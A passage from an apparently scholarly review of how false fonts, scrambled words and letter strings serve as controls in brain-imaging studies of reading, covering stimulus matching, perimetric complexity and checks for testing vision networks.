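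Ben-Shachar and colleagues conclude that the region extracts many kinds of shapes, most efficiently for words. The false fonts support the first half of that conclusion because nobody can name them, so the rising response is hard to attribute to naming. They suggest that practice explains the advantage of words, but allow that some unidentified visual feature may set words apart from the other images. Their choice of voxels may also have slightly favoured words. They selected voxels that responded more to the visible words than to fixation, apparently using the same word data they later analysed, which risks the circularity that Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn about. That problem would not affect the order of line drawings and false fonts, because neither was used to select voxels.

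### Faces, objects and the fLoc localiser

Researchers mapping visual cortex, rather than studying reading, usually compare written characters with photographs. The most widely used test of this kind is fLoc, which Stigliani, Weiner and Grill-Spector introduced in 2015. It shows blocks of images from five domains: characters, faces, bodies, places and objects. Each domain has two categories, which for characters are pseudowords and numbers. Researchers find character-selective cortex by comparing the response to characters with the response to the other four domains.

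One short fLoc test locates several kinds of region, each domain serves as a control for the others, and laboratories that use the same images can compare their results. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (St-Laurent, Pinsard and colleagues, 2025) describes scans from four people, each of whom viewed about 4,000 photographs over 33 to 36 sessions. The dataset includes fLoc, which its users can use to find the main category-selective regions in each brain.

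The five-domain localiser cannot show that a region is tuned to orthography, the letters and spelling patterns of a writing system. Only one of its domains consists of small, flat shapes in a row, so a region would respond most to that domain whether it was tuned to such shapes, to familiar characters or to plausible spelling. Including numbers makes the result even harder to interpret, since a region tuned to spelling has no obvious reason to respond to digits. The localiser of Saygin and colleagues, which Honarmand and colleagues applied to vision-language models, adds scrambled words but not false fonts.

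### Matching words with line drawings

Line drawings are a stricter control than photographs because, like words, they have thin lines and junctions as well as a name and a meaning. *Development of sensitivity versus specificity for print* (2017) compares words with faces to measure the general response to print in children aged 7 to 14 and young adults. It separately measures how specific that response is by comparing words with line drawings of nameable objects.

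Researchers disagree about whether words produce a stronger response than pictures. *Automatic top-down processing explains common left occipito-temporal responses* (2011) builds on the finding that a region in the left occipito-temporal cortex responds more to words and objects than to closely matched visual stimuli, but no more to reading words than to naming pictures. *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years* criticizes the studies from 2007 to 2011 that did find more activity for words, because they did not control for the sound and meaning of the stimuli and used tasks, such as spotting an immediate repetition, that people may solve differently for words and for pictures.

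In *Specialization for written words over objects in the visual cortex*, Szwed, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) matched words and line drawings of objects in luminance, contour length and number of features. They compared both with scrambled versions that kept the local features intact. The VWFA still responded more strongly to words, as did the early visual areas V1 and V2 and the slightly later areas V3v and V4.

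They also showed participants stimuli reduced to either the junctions or the middle segments of their lines. The VWFA partly overlapped with cortex that was particularly sensitive to junctions. If a control matches words in total line length but has too few junctions, a stronger response to words could therefore come from the junctions rather than the letters.

### What a difference in early visual cortex implies

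The stronger response in V1 and V2 casts doubt on the claim that the images matched. Neurons in V1 respond to edges of a particular orientation in a very small part of the visual field, and none of them receives enough of the image to tell a word from a drawing. The words and drawings may still have differed in something that drives these neurons, such as where the lines fell. If so, the same difference could explain some of the preference in the VWFA, which receives its visual input through these areas. Alternatively, years of reading may have changed the early areas, or later areas may send signals back to them when a reader sees a word. Szwed and colleagues favour an effect of learning but concede that remaining differences between the images might explain the early responses.

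Szwed, Qiao and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Literacy in Early Visual and Occipitotemporal Areas*, compared how French and Chinese readers responded to intact and scrambled French words. To scramble the words, they cut one-pixel gaps where strokes met and shuffled the loose strokes, keeping the amount of contrast, the length of line and the overall outline the same. In 14 French readers, the part of left V1 and V2 that represents the centre of gaze responded 22 per cent more strongly to the intact words than to the scrambled ones. In 11 Chinese readers with limited French, it showed no such difference. Both groups saw the same images, so a mismatch between words and controls could explain the French readers' result only if reading experience also played a part.

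But the paper lists two ways in which the match was still imperfect. Scrambling removed the regular gaps between letters, and it moved strokes, such as the bar along the top of T and E, away from their usual positions. A practised reader's visual system could well learn where strokes tend to fall. If so, the early response could be a real effect of reading without being a response to words or even letters.

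V1 is still a useful place to check a control. If it responds more to the words than to the control, the researcher should look for a difference in the images before claiming anything about the VWFA. An equal response doesn't guarantee that the images match. In the experiment by Ben-Shachar and colleagues, V1 responded equally to intact and phase-scrambled words, although the scrambled ones had no lines or junctions left. Researchers can make the same check in the first layers of a neural network. Most vision networks pass activity only forwards, so later layers cannot cause a difference there, although training on images with text might have shaped the early filters.

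### Strings of characters

The remaining controls look like writing. Lerma-Usabiaga used Georgian letters as a false font, replacing each letter of a Spanish word with a Georgian one. The participants did not know the script, but repeated letters stayed repeated and common letter pairs stayed common. A preference for the Spanish word may reflect familiarity with the letters or anything that familiar letters make possible, including a pronunciation and a meaning.

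Comparing words with consonant strings removes responses to single letters. *Visual word processing and experiential origins of functional selectivity* (Baker, Liu and colleagues, 2007) reported a small region in most participants that responded selectively to both words and consonant strings, compared with line drawings, strings of digits and Chinese characters. Consonant strings cannot be read as words, so the region does not need meaning or pronunciation to respond. If the study had not included consonant strings, the region would have looked selective for words.

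Consonant strings lack vowels, so they differ from words in the letters they contain. Szwed and colleagues (2014) avoided this by rearranging the letters of each word, so that only their order changed. For example, "BIGOUDIS" (hair curlers) became "GSDBIIUO". Wang, Dubarry and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the co-existence of written and spoken language coding neural populations*, used 192 words and 96 consonant strings of matched length, with a fixation cross between the blocks. A design like this lets a researcher test separately whether a region responds to letter strings and whether it responds more when the letters form a word.

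Pseudowords also control for pronunciation because people can read them aloud. Lerma-Usabiaga made them with the program Wuggy, then replaced their vowels with consonants to make the consonant strings. If a region responds more to words than to pseudowords, letters and pronunciation are unlikely explanations, which leaves meaning and familiarity with the whole word.

Equal responses to two kinds of string are harder to interpret than different responses, because the strings also differ in how much effort they require. When people decide whether a string is a real word, they reject consonant strings fastest, because a glance is enough. They take longer to accept common words, and longest to judge pseudowords, which they have to work through. A region might respond equally to words and pseudowords because it does not process meaning, or because the extra effort on pseudowords made up for a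 weaker initial response. The second case violates pure insertion, the assumption that one stimulus adds a process without changing the others.

Researchers can use several kinds of string together, as Vinckier and colleagues (2007) did with a six-step scale from false fonts to real words. The choice of strings also matters in EEG, not just fMRI. Hauk, Marchive and Volfart (2025) note that when words appear at regular intervals in a rapid stream of other strings, the pattern of EEG responses over the left occipitotemporal region depends on what kind of strings the others are.

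### How the control changes the location

If different controls remove different stages of processing, contrasts that use them should locate different areas of the brain. *Converging evidence for functional and structural segregation* (Lerma-Usabiaga, Carreiras and Paz-Alonso, 2018) reports two areas in the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex that respond to words, one behind the other. Lerma-Usabiaga's thesis describes how the choice of control separates them. It records how far forward the point with the highest t-value lies for each participant and contrast.

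The contrasts of words with checkerboards, block-scrambled words and phase-scrambled words, which the thesis calls perceptual, peaked towards the back. The contrasts with false fonts, consonant strings and pseudowords peaked further forward. Every contrast in one group differed in position from every contrast in the other, while those within a group did not differ reliably. The two groups of peaks lay near places that earlier papers had labelled as different parts of the VWFA, with centres about 15 to 21 millimetres apart. The division was the same when 31 of the participants came back after seven to ten days.

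The thesis's label for the forward group, "semantic", is too narrow. Subtracting the response to pseudowords may isolate meaning, or at least knowledge of whole words, but subtracting the response to Georgian letters also leaves letter recognition, spelling and sound. The forward peaks were also weaker and more scattered than the perceptual ones, so their average position is less reliable for predicting where the peak lies in any one reader.

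Two contrasts can peak in different parts of a region even if responses change smoothly across it, with no border between areas. Suppose the response to words is 10 at the back of the region, 8 in the middle and 6 at the front, and the response to phase-scrambled words is 4 throughout. The differences are 6, 4 and 2, so this contrast peaks at the back. If pseudowords produce 10, 7 and 3, the differences between words and pseudowords are 0, 1 and 3, so that contrast peaks at the front. *Dissociating the functions of superior and inferior parts* (Ludersdorfer, Price and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier evidence of a similar progression, from perceptual processing at the back to semantic processing further forward.

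The evidence for a real division therefore comes largely from anatomy. Lerma-Usabiaga and colleagues traced the bundles of nerve fibres that end in this cortex. The posterior area connects to the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe that helps to control attention, and the anterior area connects to the angular gyrus, which belongs to the language network. They also found differences in the microscopic structure of the grey matter. In the thesis, ten of the twelve tests of the match between contrasts and fibre endings reached significance. The two that did not were for consonant strings and pseudowords in one of the two scanning designs.

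The size of a person's perceptual contrasts in the posterior area predicted how quickly that person could judge letter strings outside the scanner. This held for words, pseudowords and even consonant strings, which people can reject without reading them. Lerma-Usabiaga infers that the area extracts visual features and is probably not exclusive to words, although comparisons with checkerboards and scrambled words identify it reliably.

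## How false fonts are built and matched to letters

Lerma-Usabiaga could use Georgian letters as a false font because none of the participants read Georgian. Other researchers invent characters that nobody can read. Vidal, Content and Chetail (2017) released two collections of invented characters, the Brussels Artificial Character Sets (BACS), for other laboratories to use.

Many researchers call a set of false-font characters a pseudofont, especially if each character corresponds to one letter in a real typeface. Typing a word in a pseudofont preserves the word's length and its pattern of repeated letters, as does Lerma-Usabiaga's substitution of Georgian letters.

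The word "font" in "false font" is slightly misleading. *Graphic complexity in writing systems* (Miton and Morin, 2021) distinguishes a script, the set of characters people use to write a language, from a font, which is one way of drawing them. Arial and Courier, for example, are two fonts for the Latin script. By these definitions, a false font is an invented script with a single font.

### What counts as a false font

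Papers use the terms inconsistently, so the images need checking. Chinese characters contain components called radicals. In *Selective Impairments in Fine Neural Tuning for Print in Chinese Children*, "false characters" have real radicals in positions where they never occur, while "pseudo characters" have the same radicals in permitted positions. A Chinese reader knows the parts of both. The study's nearest equivalent to a false font is its "stroke combinations", made by breaking up the radicals and rearranging their strokes.

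*Co-registration of eye movements and event-related potentials in connected-text paragraph reading* replaced every letter of a news article with a geometric shape. The font had fixed spacing, so each shape stood exactly where the letter had been. The shapes are therefore a good match for studying eye movements, but they may not have the strokes or junctions of the letters they replace.

A pseudoword such as "blorn" uses real letters, so it is not a false font. Scrambled letters usually lack a false font's compact, separate characters.

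Whether a foreign script can serve as a false font depends on the viewer. Georgian letters have names and sounds for anyone who reads Georgian. A vision-language model's training data may well have included Georgian text. If so, the script is not a false font for that model, even if it was one for the Spanish participants. Georgian has also been in use for a long time, so its letters may share regularities with Latin letters that a newly invented set lacks.

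### Letter-like forms in the first scans of reading

Brain-imaging researchers used invented characters almost from the start. In *Activation of extrastriate and frontal cortical areas by visual words* (1990), Petersen and colleagues showed people words, pseudowords, nonsense strings of letters and "letter-like forms". They measured brain activity with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer. Words and pseudowords activated areas in the left medial extrastriate cortex (visual cortex beyond V1, near the brain's midline), but the nonsense strings and letter-like forms did not.

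Petersen and colleagues concluded that these areas rely on learned distinctions between words and nonwords. That conclusion depends more on the nonsense strings, which had real letters, than on the letter-like forms. *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years* treats the result as confirming the group's 1988 proposal that the left extrastriate cortex processes the visual forms of words.

The fMRI study *Equivalent responses to lexical and nonlexical visual stimuli in occipital cortex* shows how a mismatch in length can imitate such a result. People silently viewed pseudowords, single false-font characters, or strings of those characters matched to the pseudowords in length. The medial occipital cortex responded more to pseudowords than to single characters, but it showed no such difference between pseudowords and false-font strings. It also responded more to the strings than to single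 characters, so the number of characters was enough to explain the difference between pseudowords and single characters. If the two studies measured the same tissue, this result is hard to reconcile with the 1990 finding, because medial cortex showed no preference for word-like strings once length was equal.

### Building a character

A designer can make a false font by splitting the letters of a real typeface into strokes and recombining them into new characters. The designer then compares each character with its matched letter on a list of properties and redraws the character if the two differ too much. Finally, the designer shows the characters to readers and rejects any that they mistake for letters.

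The last two steps conflict. A capital T has mirror symmetry, two straight strokes, three free ends and one junction, where one stroke ends at the middle of the other. Any shape that meets this description is a T, though it may be rotated or have different proportions. A T on its side looks like a vowel in the Korean alphabet, and an upside-down T is still recognizable as a T. The designer could bend the bar into an arc, but readers may then see a T in an ornate typeface. For simple letters, the designer usually has to give up an exact match on at least one property.

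The matched properties vary from one set to another. In *Reading reshapes stimulus selectivity in the visual word form area*, Chauhan, McCook and White (2024) used two false fonts in an experiment on attention, each matched to a real typeface. BACS-2, the second of the Brussels sets, matches Courier New in size, symmetry and the numbers of strokes, junctions and terminations (the free ends of strokes). PseudoSloan matches Sloan in ink area and perimetric complexity, a measure of how intricate a shape is.

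The Sloan font comes from eye charts, and Louise Sloan's original design has only ten letters: C, D, H, K, N, O, R, S, V and Z (*Grouping in object recognition*). In *PseudoSloan*, Vildavski, Lo Verde and colleagues (2022) extended the design to all 26 letters and drew two letter-like symbols to match each one. They also supplied many other symbols that vary widely in ink area and complexity.

BACS-2 and PseudoSloan are matched to letters on almost entirely different properties. A BACS-2 character could have as many junctions as a real letter but more ink, while a PseudoSloan character could have as much ink but fewer junctions. If a brain region or a network unit responds more strongly to real letters than to either set, neither mismatch alone is likely to explain the difference.

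Ready-made sets also make studies easier to compare. Without them, laboratories have drawn their own characters or adapted someone else's. *Investigating Unique Environmental Contributions to the Neural Representation of Written Words*, a study of identical twins, used a false font that resembles capital letters, adapted from Vinckier and colleagues' six-step scale.

### Perimetric complexity

Watson (2012), in *Perimetric Complexity of Binary Digital Images*, defines the measure as

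C = P² / (4πA)

where P is the length of a shape's outline, including the edges of any holes, and A is its inked area. Some researchers leave out the 4π, which multiplies every score by the same constant. With it, a solid disc scores 1, the lowest possible value. A square with sides of length 1 has an outline of 4 and an area of 1, so it scores 16/4π, or 1.27. If someone cuts a square hole half as wide in its centre, the outline grows to 6, the area falls to 0.75 and the score rises to 3.82.

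Attneave and Arnoult introduced the measure, which they called "dispersion", to explain why some shapes look more complex than others. Pelli and colleagues renamed it in 2006 and related it to how efficiently people identify letters.

For thin strokes, the formula reduces to something simpler. A stroke of length L and width w has an outline of about 2L and an area of Lw, so

C ≈ (2L)² / (4πLw) = L / (πw).

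The score is therefore roughly the total length of the strokes divided by their width and by π. It hardly depends on how the strokes fit together.

Different shapes made of ten unit squares can have the same perimeter. Ten separate squares have 40 edges in total. Joining them into a straight bar creates nine contacts, each of which hides two edges, so the bar's perimeter is 40 − 18 = 22. A staircase that turns at every square also has nine contacts and a perimeter of 22, as does an L or a T in which no four squares form a two-by-two block.

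| Shape | Outline | Area | P²/A | P²/(4πA) | Free ends | Corners | T-junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 22 | 10 | 48.4 | 3.85 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 22 | 10 | 48.4 | 3.85 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 22 | 10 | 48.4 | 3.85 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Staircase | 22 | 10 | 48.4 | 3.85 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Matching false fonts to letters on ink area and perimetric complexity does not guarantee that they match in other visual features. For example, replacing every T with a bar could preserve both measures but would remove the junctions, a feature that Szwed and colleagues linked to part of the VWFA.

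Watson also states that the complexity of two shapes together is the sum of their separate complexities. This is true only if both have the same ratio of outline to area. Squares with sides of 1 and 3 each have a complexity of 1.27, but together they have a complexity of 2.04 rather than 2.55. Characters with the same stroke width have nearly the same ratio, so the rule is approximately true within one typeface. A five-letter string is about 25 per cent more complex than a four-letter one, which is another reason to keep strings the same length.

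Measuring an outline in pixels can introduce errors. Counting the exposed edges of pixels gives the right answer for the ten-square shapes, whose sides are all horizontal or vertical. Around a disc, the exposed edges form a staircase whose total length equals the perimeter of the square enclosing the disc. Watson found that this made the disc's score 62 per cent too high, and that using more pixels did not help. Measuring the outline between the centres of the outermost pixels reduced the error to 9 per cent.

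The size of the error depends on the shape, since edge counting roughly doubles the complexity score of a long stroke at 45 degrees but leaves an upright stroke unchanged. A false font with more curves and diagonals than its letters would therefore score as more complex even if the true values were equal. The choice of method can change a score by more than the differences a designer hopes to control. One Chinese character in Watson's article scores 13.0 by edge counting, 8.5 by joining pixel centres and 9.0 by the method of Pelli and colleagues. Watson recommends first blurring the image as much as the eye would at the intended viewing distance, so that jagged edges too fine to see do not count.

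### A mismatch in stroke width

A false font that matches one typeface may not match another. In *Beyond Letters*, Taylor, Sinn and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 15 German speakers as they looked at single letters and pressed a key whenever a BACS-2 character appeared instead. Ordinary Arial has thicker strokes than BACS-2, so participants could have spotted the false characters by their thin lines without recognising any letters. To prevent this, the researchers showed the letters in a version of Arial with thinner strokes.

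This kind of mismatch also affects complexity. Under the formula for thin strokes, if the strokes of a false font are as long as those of the letters but 20 per cent thinner, its complexity is 25 per cent higher. The counts of strokes, junctions and terminations would still match.

German uses 30 letters, but Taylor and colleagues showed only 28 false characters, because BACS-2 has no counterpart for ß and its counterpart for ö did not display correctly.

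### Differences that no design can remove

Even false characters that matched letters perfectly in shape would be less familiar than letters. Showing them repeatedly reduces this difference slightly, and researchers reduce it deliberately when they train people to read artificial scripts. But once people have learned a character, it is no longer much use as an unfamiliar control.

Miton and Morin review evidence that scripts favour vertical and horizontal strokes, which are common in natural scenes, and that letters tend to have shapes that recur there. *Spontaneous Emergence of Legibility in Writing Systems* reports that scripts combine vertical or horizontal strokes with oblique ones less often than chance would predict. Among letters with mirror symmetry, a vertical axis is more common than a horizontal one.

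A false font can match real letters in the number and length of their strokes but not in their orientation, for example if half the strokes are turned to an oblique angle. A preference for letters over that font might then come from a lifetime of seeing the vertical and horizontal edges of buildings and trees, rather than from reading. A designer can match the proportions of vertical, horizontal and oblique strokes, but could match how often each whole shape occurs in the world only by using the letters themselves.

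Researchers want letters to differ from false characters in having names and sounds, but participants may make up names for the false ones, such as "the fork" or "backwards h".

People may read false-font characters that look too much like letters they know, which weakens the response difference the researcher is looking for. But if the characters look too little like letters, the difference may reflect their shapes. The designer can measure this resemblance by asking people how letter-like each character looks, or by calculating its distance from the nearest letter.

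Taylor and colleagues tested two such distances on pairs of real letters. Jaccard distance is 1 minus the fraction of two shapes' combined area where they overlap. Wasserstein distance, or "earth mover's distance", measures how much ink would have to move, and how far, to turn one shape into the other. Suppose an upright stroke two pixels wide moves two pixels to the right. It no longer overlaps its old position, so the Jaccard distance is 1, the maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is only two pixels.

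Wasserstein distance better matched the differences between brain responses to letters 150 to 225 milliseconds after the letters appeared. It is therefore a promising way to find false characters that are too similar to a letter, although it was compared with brain activity only for real letters.

A network's training data may include many more letters than a person knows. Miton and Morin's collection has over 47,000 characters from more than 133 scripts, and a simple figure with two or three strokes may well be a letter in one of them. Designers of false fonts for a model trained on text from many countries should compare the false characters with those scripts as well as with the Latin alphabet.

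### Preparing images for a network

Researchers who show false fonts to a network can control the images completely, but they also have to deal with font files, image software and the model's own processing. The following checks cover the most likely mismatches:

1. Render the words and false fonts with the same program, resolution and colours, and look at every character. Some programs replace a missing character with one from another font without warning.
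2. Match the visible height of the characters rather than the nominal font size. Chauhan and colleagues scaled all four of their fonts so that the lower-case "x", or its counterpart, was 0.41 degrees of visual angle tall.
3. Put both kinds of string in the same positions. If the positions vary, apply the same shifts to both, because a transformer that divides the image into squares may cut a character differently after a shift of a few pixels.
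4. Match the distance between the centres of neighbouring characters. It ranged only from 0.52 to 0.55 degrees across the fonts that Chauhan and colleagues used.
5. Use the same anti-aliasing, the grey pixels that smooth the edges of a character. Inspect the images again after the model has resized them, since shrinking can turn a thin black stroke pale grey.
6. Give each word a false-font counterpart with the same number of characters and the same pattern of repetition.
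7. Use several typefaces and several false fonts. A unit that prefers Courier New to BACS-2 might simply prefer some detail of Courier New, and keeping one pair of fonts for the final test would help to reveal this.
8. Test whether simple image statistics, or the responses of the network's first layers, already separate the two sets.

The Rumelhart-Siple font, an old method of drawing letters, makes it easier to produce many false fonts. Taylor and colleagues describe how it approximates all 26 letters with combinations of 14 line segments in fixed positions. There are 2,002 ways to choose five of the 14 segments, so a five-segment letter has many possible counterparts, though the researcher would have to discard those that look like letters or fall into separate pieces. The font's letters also look artificial, so results would need checking in ordinary typefaces.

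To check whether false fonts match real letters in simple image statistics, the researcher can measure each image's average brightness, ink area, perimetric complexity and contrast at each spatial frequency and orientation. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to distinguish words from false fonts using only these measurements, and tests it on characters that were not in its training set. If it is right about half the time, these statistics are unlikely to explain a unit's preference.

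The same test works with the activations of an early layer if the researcher averages each channel over the whole image. A classifier given the activation at every position could learn the shapes of individual letters and would then separate even perfectly matched sets. The researcher can also calculate d′ for each early channel. If one channel separates words from false fonts with a d′ of 1.5, the preference of a later unit with the same d′ may come from a simple filter.

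Images that fail the test can still be useful. If the words have more ink on average than the false fonts, the researcher can choose or draw pairs in which the false-font string has more ink than the word, perhaps using the extra symbols that Vildavski and colleagues supply. In those pairs, a unit that responds only to ink will respond more strongly to the false font, while a unit that responds to familiar letters should still respond more strongly to the word.

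## What false-font contrasts show in human readers

In 2005, Dehaene, Cohen and their colleagues proposed that the VWFA contains neurons tuned to larger and larger pieces of words. Neurons near the back would respond to single letters, those further forward to common pairs of letters, and those at the front to common groups of four. A word would activate all of them, a string of rare letters very few, and a false font only the neurons that detect simple strokes. To test this, Vinckier, Dehaene and colleagues (2007), in *Hierarchical Coding of Letter Strings in the Ventral Stream*, scanned 12 French readers as they looked at six types of string:

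1. false-font characters;
2. letters that are rare in French;
3. common letters in rare pairs;
4. common pairs of letters in rare groups of four;
5. common groups of four, most of which could be read aloud as pseudowords;
6. French words.

Each type of letter string adds one level of familiar structure to the one before. Each type had 320 strings, all six capitals long. The researchers made the false font by replacing each capital with an unfamiliar shape that had almost the same number of strokes and angles. They then rewrote the rare-letter strings in this font.

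The strings appeared in blocks of 20, each shown for a tenth of a second and followed by a gap of a fifth of a second. Participants pressed a button when they saw a row of hash signs, which appeared in half of the blocks. They didn't need to read anything. They caught 98.9 per cent of the targets and did equally well with every type of string.

### A gradient for letters, with false fonts out of place

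The left occipitotemporal region responded more strongly to letter strings the more they resembled words. The response rose significantly at two individual steps, from rare to common letters and from common letter pairs to common four-letter groups. It did not change significantly at the last step, from word-like strings to real words.

Vinckier and colleagues then measured the response in six small spheres along the region. At the back, the response was about the same for all six types of string. Further forward, the less a string resembled a word, the faster its response fell relative to the response to words. The change was gradual, with no sign of separate strips of cortex for single letters, letter pairs and four-letter groups. The researchers centred the spheres on points where the six types differed most in the same data, which probably exaggerates the differences. But that choice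 did not favour any particular order, and centring them on each person's strongest response to words gave the same pattern.

On the left, false fonts produced as strong a response as the two least word-like kinds of letter string, when they should have produced the weakest. In the corresponding region on the right, they produced a stronger response than any of the five kinds of letter string, and responses to those five did not differ from one another. The lingual gyrus, a neighbouring strip of cortex nearer the midline, also responded much more strongly to false fonts than to anything else, in both hemispheres.

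The researchers left false fonts out of their statistical tests of the gradient, so that result rests entirely on real letters. They offer several explanations for the unexpectedly strong response:

- The false characters could not match the letters as closely as the letter strings matched one another.
- Unfamiliar shapes may attract more attention than letters, even when the task does not involve them.
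- People may have needed more attention to find the hash signs among false characters, even though they found them just as often.
- Some of the strong signal in the lingual gyrus may have spilled into the region next to it, because each voxel was 3 millimetres wide and the researchers blurred the images slightly.

Spillover can't be the whole explanation, because it does not account for the response in the lingual gyrus itself. Imperfect matching could be the whole explanation, because the paper reports a match in strokes and angles but not in ink area or perimetric complexity.

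The difference between the hemispheres is harder to explain by mismatched stimuli alone. Both hemispheres received the same images, but the contrast between false fonts and letters differed sharply between them. A mismatch that raised the response equally on both sides would not change that difference. The left region therefore seems to favour letters in a way that the right region does not, even though the raw comparison between false fonts and rare letters showed no difference.

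The extra effort of looking at unfamiliar shapes could have offset a real preference for familiar letters, just as effort can mask a difference between words and pseudowords.

### The same false font in a matching task

The study of identical twins, *Investigating Unique Environmental Contributions to the Neural Representation of Written Words*, used an adapted version of this false font and found no preference for words over it. The researchers scanned 16 pairs of twins while they decided whether two four-character strings, one above and one below the centre of the screen, were the same. Each pair of strings appeared for 1.5 seconds.

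The researchers defined the VWFA as the area that responded more to letter strings than to digit strings in the group average. They used half of the scanning runs to find this area and the other half to measure its responses, which avoids circular selection. Its responses to words, pseudowords and false fonts did not differ significantly, but its response to consonant strings was weaker. Using a strict threshold, the researchers found no region on the underside of either hemisphere that responded more to words than to false fonts.

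The weak response to consonant strings shows that the scans could detect a preference for word-like spelling. A badly placed region or overly blurred images should have hidden that preference too, so something must have raised the response to false fonts in particular.

The task is the most likely cause. Participants took 781 milliseconds on average to compare two false-font strings, against 659 for words and 671 for consonant strings, and they made more mistakes. A reader can recognise two words at a glance and compare them as wholes, but has to check unfamiliar characters shape by shape. V1 in both hemispheres and the right-hemisphere counterpart of the VWFA also responded more to false fonts than to any of the letter strings. Longer and more careful looking could produce such a widespread increase, but so could a difference between the images. The researchers suggest that the task explains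 why their result differs from that of Vinckier and colleagues.

The region responded equally on average to words and false fonts, but the responses of identical twins were more alike for false fonts and consonant strings than for words and pseudowords. Measuring this similarity was the main purpose of the twin study. Identical twins share their genes and usually their home and school, so the weaker similarity for words and pseudowords points to experiences they do not share. The researchers suggest that the relevant experience is how much each twin has read, and what. Sixteen pairs give only rough estimates of a correlation, and measurement noise also makes twins look less alike, although the researchers found no significant difference in reliability between the four types of string.

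### Single characters and long viewing

van Leeuwen, Petersson and Hagoort (2010), in *Synaesthetic Colour in the Brain*, found a stronger response to false fonts than to familiar characters. They were studying people who see colours when they look at letters or digits, and they wanted to locate the areas that process written characters. They scanned 19 of these synaesthetes and 19 other people, who viewed single characters for 1.5 seconds each and had nothing to do but look.

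The familiar characters did not evoke colour in the synaesthetes. Most were letters and digits, but for many participants the set also included symbols such as # and %. The false fonts were Cyrillic, Greek and Arabic characters that do not resemble Latin letters or digits.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, no area of ventral visual cortex responded more strongly to familiar characters than to unfamiliar ones. Large areas of the inferior occipital and fusiform gyri, on both sides of the brain, responded more strongly to the unfamiliar characters. The main cluster on the right was about twice the size of the one on the left. The results were similar in synaesthetes and controls, so synaesthesia does not explain them.

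van Leeuwen and colleagues attribute the effect largely to familiarity. They had chosen false characters of similar visual complexity, but people see the familiar ones far more often, and 1.5 seconds of free viewing gives them time to inspect a strange shape. The match was also loose in at least one respect, since the letters and digits were all 2 degrees of visual angle tall while the other symbols ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 degrees.

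This result only partly conflicts with the French one. A single letter has no spelling pattern and usually no meaning, so comparing it with a false font leaves out most of what separates a word from a false-font string. Vinckier and colleagues also compared false fonts with rare letters, which lack familiar spelling too, and found no difference in the left hemisphere and a stronger response to false fonts in the right. The two studies disagree mainly about the left hemisphere, where the single-letter study found a stronger response to false fonts.

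### Small patches in individual readers

All three studies combined data across people after aligning their brains, and blurred the images to some extent. Zhan and colleagues did neither in their main analyses at 7 tesla. They also reused the false font from 2007, so their results are a good test of how much averaging matters.

Blurring can hide a small patch's preference for words. Suppose the patch responds at 10 to words and 4 to false fonts, while the tissue around it responds at 4 to words and 6 to false fonts. If a blurred voxel takes a quarter of its value from the patch and three quarters from the surrounding tissue, its response to words is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5, and its response to false fonts is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5. The researcher would see no preference, although the patch responds more than twice as strongly to words as to false fonts. Averaging across people has a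 similar effect when their patches lie in different places.

In the 21 readers of English and French, the patches that responded more strongly to words than to faces, bodies, houses and tools also tended to respond more strongly to words than to false fonts. From the back of the brain to the front, the response to false fonts fell roughly four to five times as steeply as the response to words, so the difference became very large in the patches furthest forward.

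These figures probably overstate the gap, because Zhan and colleagues compared words with false fonts in the same localiser run they had used to find the patches. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn about this kind of circular selection, although noise is unlikely to account for such a large gap. Zhan and colleagues also cite recordings from electrodes inside the brain, in which word-selective sites towards the front responded more to words than to false fonts or rare letters.

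The main part of the experiment provides cleaner evidence about letters because it used separate runs. In these runs, participants saw strings whose letters, letter pairs and four-letter groups were rare or common, but no false fonts. About half of the word-selective patches in ventral visual cortex responded more strongly as the strings became more like words, compared with a tenth of the face-selective patches. The back-to-front gradient appeared in the left hemisphere of 19 of the 21 readers.

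Zhan and colleagues conclude that the broad, almost continuous gradient reported in 2007 came from coarser images, blurring and averaging. Only scattered patches and their immediate surroundings are sensitive to spelling. Even at this resolution, the researchers found no chain of patches devoted first to letters, then to pairs, then to groups of four. Nearly all the patches responded to strings of rare letters, and those further forward showed a stronger preference for word-like strings.

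*The position of visual word forms in the anatomical and representational space* reports another 7-tesla experiment, in which 19 people saw images from 20 categories, including a fake script. The researchers also analysed each brain separately without blurring the data, and consistently found three word-selective clusters in the left hemisphere. The two studies differ on how neatly the patches group together, but neither found a single uniform area.

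### False fonts as a check on two scripts

Zhan and colleagues also used false fonts when they scanned ten people who read both English and Chinese. The readers of English and French had used the same patches for both languages, but in eight of the ten readers of English and Chinese, some patches around the fusiform gyrus responded more to Chinese words than to English ones. Of these 31 patches, 25 also responded more to faces than to bodies, houses and tools.

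Chinese characters look different from Latin letters, so a patch might prefer Chinese words merely because of their shapes. To check, the researchers compared the difference in response between Chinese and English words with the difference between two unreadable controls, loose Chinese strokes and the false font. Suppose a patch responds at 8 to Chinese words and 5 to English words, a difference of 3. Shape alone could explain that difference if the patch also responds at 6 to the strokes and 3 to the false font, but not if it responds at 3 to both.

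This interaction was significant in 11 of the 31 patches. It was in the same direction in most of the others, so the data do not show that shape explains their preference either. The test requires each control to preserve the visual properties that differ between the two scripts, but the false font need not match English letters in every respect.

### Finding words by their rhythm

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It locates activity only roughly but tracks changes from one millisecond to the next. One EEG signal, the N1, is a negative voltage that peaks roughly 170 milliseconds after an image appears. Earlier studies had found a larger N1 for words than for false fonts. *Can prediction error explain predictability effects on the N1 during picture-word verification?* (Taylor, Rousselet and Sereno, 2024) used this difference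 as a localiser. For each of 68 readers, the researchers picked the electrode and the moment at which responses to words and BACS-2 strings differed most in the expected direction. They then tested their hypothesis in a separate task.

Another method, frequency tagging, presents strings at a regular rate. In a typical version, ten strings appear each second and every fifth one is a word, so words appear twice a second. The four strings between words might be in a pseudofont. Participants watch for an occasional change of colour and do not have to read.

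The method works because a regular stream produces a regular response. Let a be the size of the brain's response to each pseudofont string and b the size of its response to each word, and assume for simplicity that both responses have the same shape over time. The recording is then the sum of two parts:

- a response of size a to every string, which repeats ten times a second;
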